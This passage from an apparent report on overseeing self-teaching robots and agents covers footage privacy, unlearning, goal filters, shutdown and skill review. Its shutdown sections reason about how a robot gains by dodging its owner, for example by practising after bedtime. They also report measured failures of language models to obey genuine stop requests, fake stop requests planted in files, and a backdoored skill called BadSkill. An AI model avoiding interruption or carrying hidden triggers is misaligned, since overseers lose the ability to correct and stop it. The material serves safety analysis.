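| Know-how | Cracks an egg with one hand without breaking the yolk | Unchanged |

Even to hide identity, blurring has to be extremely reliable. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames. If a face appears in a tenth of them and the software misses one face in a thousand, about 11 frames will show it unblurred, and one clear frame is enough to recognise somebody. A head camera rarely films its wearer's face, but Yedid Hoshen and Shmuel Peleg showed in 2016 that software could recognise the wearer from the way the camera moved during a few seconds of walking. SFLC.in's *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* calls face-blurring "fundamentally inadequate" as protection.

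Anonymising a video leaves the know-how in it, because the know-how is what the company wants. A robot that learns by imitation has to see what the hands do, and blurring faces leaves the hands visible. Blurring the hand movements too would protect the know-how, but then nobody would buy the footage. A promise to anonymise a video therefore covers only identity, and know-how needs a different kind of protection.

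### Bystanders in public places

A bystander is someone a camera records who is not its intended subject. Brown and colleagues had several hundred passers-by in six hours of video and considered it impractical to ask them all for consent. Asking would also have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to study. If 300 people passed a cleaning robot in an hour and asking each one took half a minute, asking them all would take two and a half hours.

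The researchers relied on other safeguards. The airport authority gave written permission, and the cleaning staff who guided them consented. The researchers wore signs saying they were recording, put a similar sign on the robot that carried a camera, and turned their own cameras away from people who looked uncomfortable. Nobody asked them to stop, but this is weak evidence of approval, since passengers who objected may have been in too much of a hurry to say so.

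Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, sent two wheeled rubbish bins into a New York plaza, where hidden researchers steered them by remote control. A camera on each bin recorded sound and video in every direction. In interviews with 65 individuals or groups, 14 people raised concerns about the cameras. One called them "kind of intrusive and perhaps non-consensual". Concern was probably more common than this, because people who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse an interview. Two more cameras high on a café wall went mostly unnoticed, so a robot may draw objections partly because it makes the recording visible.

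Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, explain why they put up no notices before deploying their robotic bins. Posters might have driven some people away and attracted others who came just for the robots. Instead, the team asked people for consent after they had interacted with a bin, and didn't ask those who only walked past. It recorded spoken consent because a signed form would have created the only document linking a person to the study.

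A university ethics board had approved this arrangement after finding that the risk was minimal and the study impractical without it. Those reasons apply less well to a commercial robot that learns all day. The bins in the Manhattan study were out for ten hours, whereas a delivery robot could film the same commuter every morning for years and learn that person's habits. A company could reduce the risk by having the robot discard images of passers-by after using them to avoid collisions. Bu and colleagues suggest that robots carry symbols showing what happens to their footage, much as the recycling symbol shows what happens to rubbish.

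### A clean flat in exchange for video

In May 2026 a startup called Shift began offering New Yorkers free house cleaning if they let the cleaners film the work with head cameras. Its German parent company, MicroAGI, anonymises such footage and sells it to AI laboratories, according to Semafor's *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots* (2026). Shift's US manager said the company quickly had "thousands and thousands of bookings".

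This is a hard case because the arrangement handles consent well. Shift's *Free Home Cleaning in NYC* says openly that the video will help train household robots, and the customer must be present to give permission. Unlike in the Indian factories, nobody's job depends on agreeing, and anyone who dislikes the deal can decline and clean their own home. The company also promises to blur faces, screens, identity cards, papers and phones.

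Even after blurring, the footage may show what a customer eats and how many people share the bed, because Shift's cleaners will tidy wardrobes, organise pantries and change bed linen. Shift says it shares footage with annotators, who prepare it for training. It promises to blur sensitive details before the footage is "ever used", but doesn't say whether the annotators see it before or after the blurring. The order matters because the Roomba pictures leaked during annotation.

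Gizmodo's *A Company Will Clean Your Nasty Apartment For Free* found no explanation in Shift's published answers of how to have a video removed later. The customer may also live with other people. The Mozilla Foundation's mock sales pitch for a laundry robot includes the line "Your spouse is opting you in". A flatmate whose prescriptions are in the bathroom cabinet has the same privacy interest in the recording as the customer and benefits equally from the cleaning, but may never have seen the terms.

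For an adult who lives alone, the exchange seems acceptable. People routinely let cleaners see their homes, and this customer knows that the video will be licensed to others. In a shared home, every resident should have to agree, and the cleaner should skip the rooms of anyone who doesn't. Shift could hold the footage for a week or so before licensing it, so that a customer who remembers a letter left on the kitchen table can have the video deleted while that is still simple. The video also records the cleaner's know-how, for which the cleaner gets a fee.

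### After the recording becomes a model

People can sometimes extract personal details from a trained model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had extracted hundreds of passages word for word from the language model GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 they recovered photographs of individual people from image generators. Models are more likely to reproduce material that appears many times in the training data, so training on footage from a robot that films the same kitchen every day could be a privacy risk.

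A model that outputs only movements can't produce a photograph, but its movements can still reveal private information. If the household robot has learned that its owner keeps a key behind the flour, a visitor who asks it to open the cupboard will see where it reaches. Such details are easier to extract from agents with written memories, which may store them in a file in plain words.

Deleting the video doesn't undo any of this. During training, each example slightly changes the weights, and every later change starts from the weights that the earlier ones produced. No particular group of numbers holds the owner's breakfast. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove an example's influence after the fact. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ all the data and $F$ the part to forget. An unlearning method $U$ is exact if

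$$U(A(D), D, F) \;\text{ has the same distribution as }\; A(D \setminus F).$$

The result should be indistinguishable from a model that never saw $F$. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Retraining from scratch without $F$ achieves this, but doing so for every request is far too expensive for a large model.

*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes an exact method that requires less retraining. The developer splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. With 20 equal groups, a request from one home means retraining on 5% of the data. But 20 requests from randomly chosen homes would affect $20(1-0.95^{20}) \approx 13$ groups on average, or almost two-thirds of the data. Each model also learns from fewer homes, so it may work less well in a new one.

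Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers. They are much faster than retraining without the data, but may only hide the information. At a 2025 conference, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues presented tests of several such methods on language models. The methods were designed to keep the models useful, and the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average. After the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, a routine step for running a model on a small computer, the figure rose to 83%. A household robot might need a model compressed in this way. As of 2026, researchers still judge approximate methods against retraining without the data.

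Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping what a robot learns in each home separate from its general model. The robot in *On Bringing Robots Home* started with a general model and trained briefly in each new home. If the results of that training stay in the home and never feed back into the general model, deleting them removes everything the robot learned there. This doesn't work for the 22 homes that supplied the original data, because the general model was trained on their recordings.

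Exact unlearning wouldn't remove a skill that many people demonstrated. If 500 tailors demonstrate the same stitch and one withdraws, a model trained on the other 499 will still sew it. The model would no longer contain that tailor's identity and habits, but it would be just as able to do the tailor's job.

### What European law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about people who can be identified. Its principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect such data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. A company that filmed kitchens to stop its robot bumping into tables would have trouble justifying the sale of that video to an insurer. It might be able to train another robot on the video, but it would have to consider how closely the purposes are related, what people expected when it filmed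 them, and how the new use could affect them.

People can demand erasure when, for example, the company no longer needs their data or they withdraw the consent it relied on. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data, such as training a model, unlawful. Instead of relying on consent, companies may claim a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't outweigh. People can then object, and the company has to stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

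A person who records family life for purely household purposes is exempt from the GDPR, but a manufacturer that receives the video isn't. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the household exemption didn't cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. A robot that films the pavement while taking out the rubbish could raise the same issue for its owner.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a trained model isn't automatically anonymous because it consists of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting training data about individuals from it, or getting such data by asking it questions, is insignificant, taking into account all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order the company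 to erase the data or, in some cases, the model itself. But if the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use.

This test makes sense for privacy, but it protects workers only while they can be identified. A tailor has rights over a video, including the parts that show technique, as long as it can be linked to them. A model that has learned the technique and kept nothing that could identify the tailor is anonymous, so those rights don't apply to it. A company therefore gains more freedom to use the skill by protecting the tailor's identity better. Other laws offer little help, because copyright doesn't cover a method of working and a stitch that hundreds of people use every day is not a trade secret.

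### India's data-protection act and the head-camera inquiry

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in 2023, requires consent to be free, specific and informed. People can withdraw consent and ask for their data to be erased, but the Act has no general right to object like the one in the GDPR. It also lets employers use some data without consent for purposes of employment. Using footage to monitor a factory's output might qualify. Selling that footage to a robotics company is much harder to describe as a purpose of employment, though a court could disagree.

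The government did not issue the rules implementing the act until November 2025. Nishith Desai Associates, an Indian law firm, says the rules take effect in phases until May 2027 and that officials have talked of moving faster. A digital policy specialist told DW that the act and rules were likely to remain "paper milestones" for real privacy.

Head cameras arrived before the rules had fully taken effect. In May 2026 India's IT ministry began investigating Human Archive, a startup with Silicon Valley backing that puts camera headsets on gig workers to collect data for robots. OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, says the inquiry concerns consent and data privacy, and lists job loss only as a possible future harm. The ministry could therefore close the case if every worker had given proper written consent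 and every face was blurred, without considering what the workers had taught the robots.

The government has since shown interest in broader rules. TechRepublic's *India’s AI Hardware Scrutiny Puts Biometric Devices in Focus* (2026) reported in June that the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, thought cameras and sensors connected to AI might need stronger oversight. In July, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Krishnan said the government would begin drafting a law on AI, although in December 2025 it had preferred to rely on existing laws. Daily Excelsior's *India’s GIG Workers Need a Foolproof Labour-Sensitive Data Protection Law* criticises the 2023 act for containing no principles of labour law. A new law could fill that gap by giving workers a say in the sale of recordings of their work, even when no one can recognise them in the video.

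## Oversight of which goals an agent may set and where it may practise

It is easiest to stop a household robot from learning to open a locked cupboard before it starts practising. Its maker can take the goal off its list or have software screen the goals it proposes. Its owner can approve goals in person, suggest better ones, or let it practise only where it can do little damage. If none of this works, somebody has to interrupt the practice, and an agent that values its own learning may have a reason to avoid this.

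### Limiting the goals an agent can represent

Deleting a goal from a fixed list is the strictest control available, at least until the agent can write new goals in its own words. But the list limits only the agent's goals, not the actions it takes to reach them. Suppose "open the locked cupboard" has been deleted from a robot's list, but "fetch the dishwasher tablets" remains. If the tablets are in that cupboard, the robot will still try to open the latch. A designer would have to delete every goal that might require opening the cupboard, or also limit the robot's actions, for instance by capping the force of its gripper.

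Where the possible goals are too many to list, Sheth and colleagues suggest letting an agent explore only within a small distance $\epsilon$ of behaviour that people already know to be safe. This distance is hard to measure. Twisting open a medicine bottle is nearly the same movement as twisting open a stiff jar, but can be more dangerous. The agent may also drift if every behaviour that causes no trouble is added to the safe set. After fifty steps, it may be $50\epsilon$ away from anything a person has examined. Keeping the original set fixed would prevent this, but the agent would soon run out of new things to learn.

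### Screening goals against written rules

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes robots at Google DeepMind that proposed their own tasks in real offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts. One model described the scene in front of the robot, and a language model proposed tasks involving the objects in it. In a second prompt, the language model had to assign each task to a suitable control method or reject it. Both prompts included a "robot constitution" that banned actions such as handling sharp objects or interacting with people and animals, and listed the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm.

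The researchers checked 259 proposed tasks by hand to see how well the screening worked.

| | Accepted by the filter | Rejected by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | 200 | 28 |
| Unsuitable tasks | 14 | 17 |

The share of suitable tasks rose modestly, from 88% to 93%. The filter missed almost half of the unsuitable tasks and threw out more good tasks than bad ones. "Unsuitable" included tasks that were merely impossible for the robot, so the 14 it missed weren't all dangerous. In a harder test, with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals in the scenes, only 18% of proposals were safe and feasible when the prompts had no rules and there was no filter. With the constitution in both prompts, the figure was 83%, so about one in six accepted tasks was still unsuitable.

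Longer and better-tested rules may help. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write rules from pictures of hazardous scenes and from hospital injury reports, then amend them automatically. The best constitution agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time. They also compared short and long constitutions. A very short one, like "do what's best for humanity", leaves most of the interpretation to the model, while a long and prescriptive one is more robust if that model is compromised.

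That finding matters for agents that teach themselves, because their learning may change the interpreting model. Several of the agents in the misevolution experiments refused fewer harmful requests after learning from harmless work. If a robot screens its own goals with a model it is also training, that model could come to apply the same constitution more leniently. A separate model that the robot can't train would avoid this. Even then, the filter checks only a description of the goal, and a goal such as "Find out where everything is kept" sounds harmless but involves opening every drawer in the house.

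### Asking a person to approve

In AutoRT, the 14 unsuitable tasks that got through were all meant for a person to carry out by remote control, and the human operators refused all of them. The prompt for those tasks was written to produce variety, with lines such as "none of these tasks should be simple pick and place". The refusals are good evidence for human approval, but these operators were unusually well placed to judge, since they could see the scene and were about to move the arm themselves. Otherwise, each supervisor watched three to five mobile robots and couldn't have considered every task that closely.

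The workload depends on whether people approve each goal or each attempt at one. The agent in Little-Zoo had 25,000 possible goals and practised for 500,000 episodes. At ten seconds per decision, approving each goal once would take about 69 hours, and approving each attempt would take almost 1,400. Approving goals is therefore feasible when the list is fixed, but an agent that keeps inventing goals would need new approvals for as long as it does so.

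Sheth and colleagues recommend layers of oversight, in which automatic monitors that are cheap to run check everything and pass worrying cases to people. This saves time if the monitors reliably flag the worrying cases. If people had reviewed only the 45 tasks that AutoRT's filter rejected, they would have recovered 28 good ones but missed the 14 bad ones that the filter accepted. It would be sensible to send people a random sample of the accepted goals too, so that they could at least estimate how many bad ones were getting through.

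### Suggesting better goals

An owner can also steer the robot without forbidding anything. Sigaud and colleagues based their proposal for guided play on research into how tutors work with children. A tutor interests the child in a goal, keeps the child working towards it, and manages frustration so that the child doesn't give up. Some of this research suggests letting children play with a toy before the tutor steps in, because they develop interests that the tutor can build on.

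In 2021, Sigaud and colleagues compared three early systems against a checklist of what teachable agents would need. None could learn by watching somebody or recognise that a person was trying to teach it. Language models have since made it much easier to give agents suggestions. In AutoRT, adding guidance such as "how would you clean this mess?" to the prompt raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61%, though about four in ten were still irrelevant.

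The agent's own interests can also outweigh a suggestion. The kitchen robot, whose recent progress was 0.30 on the cupboard, 0.02 on loading plates and zero on the top shelf, chose the cupboard 82% of the time. If the owner suggests plates, and the designer has made a suggestion count as an extra 0.10 of progress, the chance of plates rises from 12% to about 30%, but the robot still picks the cupboard 64% of the time. The suggestion would have to count for 0.28 to make the two equally likely. So although suggestions are a good way to get the robot to learn something useful, they don't reliably keep it from learning something dangerous.

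Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, proposed making it harder for any single goal to dominate an agent's behaviour. Designers would specify only a few competing top-level goals and let the agent discover the lower ones. The agent would also have "goal fatigue", meaning that the longer it suppressed its other goals, the harder it would be to keep suppressing them. This would get the robot away from the cupboard for a while, but nothing in the proposal would stop it from returning after a rest. The proposal is untested and relies on an analogy with human psychology, even though people can still form obsessions.

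### Playgrounds

Cloos and colleagues propose a playground, a sandbox in which an agent may explore freely while everything it does is recorded. Outside the playground, the agent would strictly follow instructions. They acknowledge that training an agent only to play could upset the balance between initiative and obedience, so they want developers to combine play with existing safety training.

The playground has to contain the agent, which didn't happen with ROME or the first agents on the island. Somebody also has to decide whether the agent is inside the playground. It would be risky to leave this to the agent, since a realistic simulation and a remote-controlled machine can look identical in text. Instead, the harness could prompt the agent to continue while it is inside the playground, and start only goals that came from a user when it is outside. This can't guarantee that habits stay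 in the playground. People want the useful ones to carry over, and a habit of throwing things to see what happens may carry over with them.

A robot in a home has no such walls, and *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that simulation covers only part of the need. The paper's system, Thea, puts fixed checks between the model and the motors that the model can't skip or override. Thea carries out one physical action at a time, can ask the user when it is unsure, and halts after too many failures. Halting can cut short learning by trial and error. If the robot opens a latch on 20% of attempts and the limit is five failures in a row, it has about a one-in-three chance of being halted before its first success. A maker could instead provide a physical playground, such as an empty room with spare latches and plastic plates, where failures do little harm.

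### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

Suppose the robot expects to gain 10 units of learning from an evening at the latch. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its owner will stop it, in which case it gains nothing. Its expected gain is $0.7 \times 10 = 7$. If it could rule out the interruption, it would expect 10. Avoiding the stop is therefore worth up to

$$0.3 \times 10 = 3$$

units, and the robot will do it if the cost is any lower. Waiting until the owner has gone to bed might cost only 1. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this as the default for any agent that understands how being switched off would affect its goals. The robot doesn't have to fear being off or value its own existence. It only has to prefer more learning to less and be able to foresee the stop.

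Many of today's self-directed learners can't predict what people will do. The formula in Little-Zoo, for example, uses past success rates and doesn't include any such prediction. Language-model agents can make these predictions, and there are now good measurements of what they do when asked to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of half-finished programming work and had seven models respond, 63,000 times in all. The models could check a signature to confirm that the request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests across three collections of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B.

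Some of the models' explanations resemble the argument about lost learning. The explanation "task comes first" accounted for 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the collection. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine and still asked to postpone the stop because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In one collection, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a job to 1.2% near the end. But a stated reason may not be the real cause, and in most of the failures on the two standard benchmarks, the model carried on with the job rather than refusing outright.

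These were assigned tasks, so the results don't transfer directly to goals an agent chose itself. A model may carry on with a user's job partly because the user asked for it, and might drop its own project more readily. Agents also shouldn't obey every stop request, since some may be fake. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid fake requests in files the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for one. But without the check, Fable 5 ignored 23% of the genuine requests on one collection, up from none.

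### Learning as if nobody will interrupt again

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without foresight. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody intended to teach it that.

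Their solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy, not as a feature of the world, and to have the robot learn as if no interruption will ever happen again. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A common method called Q-learning updates it like this:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

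Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The maximum is over all the actions the agent could take next, so the update is the same even if a person forces the agent to take a different one. A similar method, Sarsa, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

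In the cupboard example, suppose trying the latch is worth 10, backing away is worth nothing, and the owner forces the robot to back away 30% of the time. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values walking to the cupboard at 10, because it leaves out the loss from interruptions, while Sarsa values it at 7. If practising at night is worth 9, because the robot sees less well, a Sarsa robot learns to wait until the owner goes to bed, while a Q-learning robot goes in the daytime despite the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa can be fixed by replacing the forced action in its update with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

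Their proofs for these two methods apply in the long run, in a finite world where the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent also has to keep exploring, so the button must sometimes fail to interrupt it at first, with the chance of success rising towards certainty. They left open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, which developers normally use for reinforcement learning on language models, can be made safe in this way. The proofs also don't cover an agent's notes. An agent that writes "owner stops me at the cupboard before ten" has learned about the interruptions, whatever its update rule.

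A bigger difficulty for self-directed agents is that safe interruptibility assumes the reward is already correct. In the warehouse, the robot is shut down because of rain, and its goal of carrying boxes is fine. But the owner who pulls the robot away from the cupboard is objecting to the goal. A safely interruptible robot won't resist, but it will return to the latch the next day because it has learned nothing from being stopped. A robot that does learn from the stop might learn that the cupboard is off limits, or that it should practise when nobody is watching, depending on how it interprets the interruption.

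### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that reasons about what an interruption means. Its goal is to do whatever the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

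| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best for the robot because the human lets good plans through and blocks bad ones. The robot keeps its off switch working because the switch prevents actions that would be mistakes by its own objective.

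The incentive to wait gets weaker as the robot becomes more confident or the human less reliable. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 14e$, which is still better than switching off as long as $e$ is below about 43%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth $9.5 - 10.5e$, so the robot will bypass a human who errs more than about 9.5% of the time. A robot that is completely certain will wait only for a human who never errs. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

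Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself. A curious agent with a search engine and a year of household video has many such sources.

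### When the goal is the agent's own

The argument for waiting no longer holds if the robot's goal is its own learning. The robot can measure its success rate at the latch better than its owner can, so it learns nothing about its progress from the owner's objection. In the game, the robot is certain that practice is worth 10, and the owner presses the switch 30% of the time for reasons unrelated to that value. Waiting for permission is worth 7 and going ahead is worth 10, so the robot again gains 3 units by avoiding the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a switch that lightning might trip. A robot that already knows which option it prefers has no reason to leave the decision to chance.

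The incentive returns if the choice of goal is itself a guess about what people want. The robot would then treat "learn to open the cupboard" as something its owner might or might not welcome. Suppose it starts out 60% confident that the owner would, and expects an objection 10% of the time if the goal is welcome and 90% of the time if it isn't. After an objection, its confidence falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} \approx 14\%.$$

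With the payoffs from the table, going ahead is now worth about −16, so the robot drops the goal. It could still use learning progress to choose among goals that people probably welcome.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has a mechanism that could support this. Earlier assistive robots usually worked from a fixed list of goals the person might have. In the newer method, the robot keeps a weighted set of guesses about the person's goal and adds, removes or reweights them as evidence comes in. The method is designed to infer what somebody is trying to do at the moment, and nobody has shown that it works for inferring what they would like a robot to learn. The set also has to include the right guess. If none of the guesses allows for something dangerous in the cupboard, the robot may interpret the owner's objection as a complaint about the noise.

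The agent also has to stay uncertain about what people want. After a thousand approvals, a robot may be so sure of its owner's wishes that it sees little reason to ask about the next goal. An agent that can revise its own standard of success could lose the uncertainty altogether by deciding that progress is what counts. So the agent must not be able to rewrite the part of itself that represents doubt about people's wishes.

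Some proposals do not rely on this uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, so even an agent with a firm goal could learn to defer. However, further training on the agent's own goals might erode this habit. Elliott Thornley proposes building agents with no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they would not give anything up to avoid being stopped. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can reduce performance and that such an agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a stop command as a certainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews the arguments for and against the view that ordinary training already produces agents that defer, and finds no result that settles the question.

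An owner also needs more than a robot that is willing to stop. If the robot has written a program that tests electronic locks overnight, the program may keep running after the robot is switched off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore requires every sub-agent that an agent creates to accept shutdown too. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil should put it down before stopping, which fits the argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that the right response to a stop request depends on the circumstances.

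### Whether limits defeat the purpose

The best argument against limiting goals is that people can't recognise the valuable ones in advance. No reviewer would have seen much point in an island agent's plan to throw a block in mid-jump, but it led to a technique the designers didn't know was possible. Sheth and colleagues mention FunSearch, which took about a million iterations to find a better method of packing items into bins. Most of those steps would have looked worthless on their own. A reviewer who approves only goals with an obvious use will reject the ones people couldn't have thought of themselves, which leaves little reason to let the agent choose. AutoRT's filter shows that even a safety rule can remove such goals.

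The best counterargument is that open-ended learning has never depended on unlimited goals. The agent that discovered the mid-jump throw was in a sealed world with six commands and no internet. AutoRT's robots followed a constitution and still attempted more than 6,650 different instructions, and the tasks that passed the filter were more varied in their wording than the tasks people had designed for three earlier projects. Limits can also speed up learning. In Little-Zoo, the agent learned faster when experts sorted its goals so that it could quickly dismiss the impossible ones. An agent has time for only a small fraction of the goals it could pursue, so it may lose very little if a few dangerous ones are ruled out.

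The second argument is stronger when limits are based on harm, and the first when they are based on usefulness. A kitchen robot barred from locks, medicines and knives still has thousands of things to learn, but if it had to justify each goal beforehand, it would learn only what its owner already had in mind. This favours letting the agent pursue pointless goals in a playground, screening them only for danger, and requiring stricter approval wherever its actions can't be undone. A harmless goal can still teach a dangerous skill, so somebody also has to examine what the agent has learned.

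## Oversight of the skills an agent has acquired

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to open stiff lids after a week in a practice room full of spare jars. Its owner approved the goal and wants the skill. But the same grip and twist might open a medicine bottle, so somebody should examine the skill before the robot uses it around the house.

The robot has saved the skill as a folder containing written instructions and a short program. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill collections that change over time, found that such folders are now the dominant skill format for language-model agents. Researchers have designed controls for these folders mostly with computer work in mind, but the same controls could apply to the robot's.

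### From first record to withdrawal

A review starts with a record of where the skill came from. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes software from Zep in which each skill cites the records of earlier work it is based on. Only successes that a trusted check has confirmed can support a new skill. If a person deletes one of the records, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, and the software schedules a repair. The jar skill might cite forty practice attempts and two videos of the owner. If the owner deleted the videos, the robot could not use the skill until it had rebuilt it from practice alone. The owner would then have a stronger form of withdrawal than Meta's employees or the garment workers in Delhi had.

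Somebody could tamper with a skill after the agent has recorded it. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, therefore recommends that authors cryptographically sign each skill package. The signature shows who supplied the skill and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but not that the skill is safe.

The next step is to test the skill in a sandbox. The robot could try fifty lids it has never practised on, and then a few containers it shouldn't be able to open. Someone other than the robot should write these tests, because OpenSkill's agent often passed its own tests and then scored zero on the real ones. Automatic testers can't fully replace experts. Li cites an audit of 75 medical research skills in which 57.3% fell below the standard for even a limited release. The automatic audit's agreement with the experts was only 0.449, where 1 is perfect agreement.

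If the skill passes, the owner can approve it for particular uses. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that every skill carry a signed list of the capabilities it needs. The software that runs the agent would refuse any tool call that needs an unlisted capability and require an explicit, recorded decision before any action that can't be undone. Zep's software can also require human approval for every skill that uses certain tools.

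These lists suit computers, where "read files" and "send email" are separate permissions. The robot's jar-opening skill needs permission to grip and twist, which would let it open medicine bottles as well as jam jars. People approving the skill would have to name objects and places, such as "food jars on the kitchen counter", and the robot would have to recognise them reliably.

Review should continue after approval, because a skill may behave differently in use. *SoK* recommends watching for unexpected tool calls, heavy resource use and attempts to reach things outside the skill's scope, and lowering the trust level of any skill that does one of these. If the robot runs the jar skill in the bathroom, for example, that should trigger an alert.

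The owner may eventually want to withdraw the skill. *SkillWiki* (2026) followed one skill, built from software documentation, through production, checking, release, repair, retirement and archiving. This shows that the stages can work together for a single skill, but the system's developers haven't yet evaluated it on collections of tens of thousands. Deleting a skill can also break others that depend on it, such as a robot's sandwich routine that calls the jar skill, so the software has to track these dependencies.

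The software in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* rejects an older signed version of a skill once it has received a newer one, so nobody can quietly restore a version with a known fault. An owner who wants an older version back would have to sign it again under a new version number.

Few existing systems do all of this. According to Li, developers mostly check whether a skill is useful, not whether it is malicious, and scanners for malicious skills examine one skill at a time.

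### Which skills people can read, change and undo

All of these controls are easier to apply to skills stored in a folder than to skills stored in a model's weights. The table compares the four places where an agent can keep a skill. It draws partly on Li's comparison of skill formats, which covers whether people can inspect each format, edit it without retraining, and test it.

| Where the skill sits | Can a person inspect it? | Can a person edit it? | How to test it | How to undo it |
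|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes, by reading the notes | Yes, line by line | Compare the agent with and without the note | Delete the note and any later notes based on it |
| Tools | Yes, by reading the code | Yes | Run the program on known cases | Delete the program, then check whatever calls it |
| Workflow | Yes, if it consists of written steps or code | Yes | Run the whole workflow, since the order of steps matters | Restore the earlier arrangement |
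| Weights | No | Only by more training | Give the agent tasks and watch what it does | Retrain it or restore an earlier version |

This is partly why Yan and colleagues chose written skills for OpenSkill. They describe changes to weights as expensive, tied to one model and opaque. But a written skill is easy to copy. If the owner's robot has shared its jar folder with a neighbour's robot, deleting the original leaves the neighbour's copy in place.

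A reviewer who can open a skill's files may still miss what is harmful in them. Li describes an attack called BadSkill, in which the skill's folder contains a small trained model with a hidden trigger. The instructions look ordinary because the malicious behaviour is in the model's weights. The attack worked 97.5% to 99.5% of the time, and the skill still did its normal job almost as well as before.

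A skill that nobody can read may still be easy to remove. Some developers put skills in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that attaches to the main model. If the adapter has stayed separate, they can detach it and get the original model back. This is most useful when each adapter holds one skill, because removing an adapter removes every skill in it.

Without an adapter, restoring an earlier copy of the robot's weights also erases whatever it has learned since. The developer could repeat the later training without the material that caused the problem, but would need a record of which material that was. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A reviewer who reads an agent's written reasoning may therefore find no trace of a skill stored in its weights.

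### Why fifty safe skills may be unsafe together

Suppose the robot has one skill for reading labels and another for opening bottles. Neither is worrying on its own, but together they let it find a particular medicine and open it. An agent with 50 skills has

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{2} = 1{,}225$$

pairs, and 19,600 groups of three. At two minutes each, the pairs would take a reviewer about 41 hours and the groups of three about 650.

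*Runaway Reaction* (2026) expresses the problem as a theorem. Let $G(s)$ be everything skill $s$ can do, $s_i \oplus s_j$ the combination of two skills, and $Q$ the set of safe behaviour. Then

$$G(s_i \oplus s_j) \subseteq Q \;\Rightarrow\; G(s_i) \subseteq Q \text{ and } G(s_j) \subseteq Q,$$

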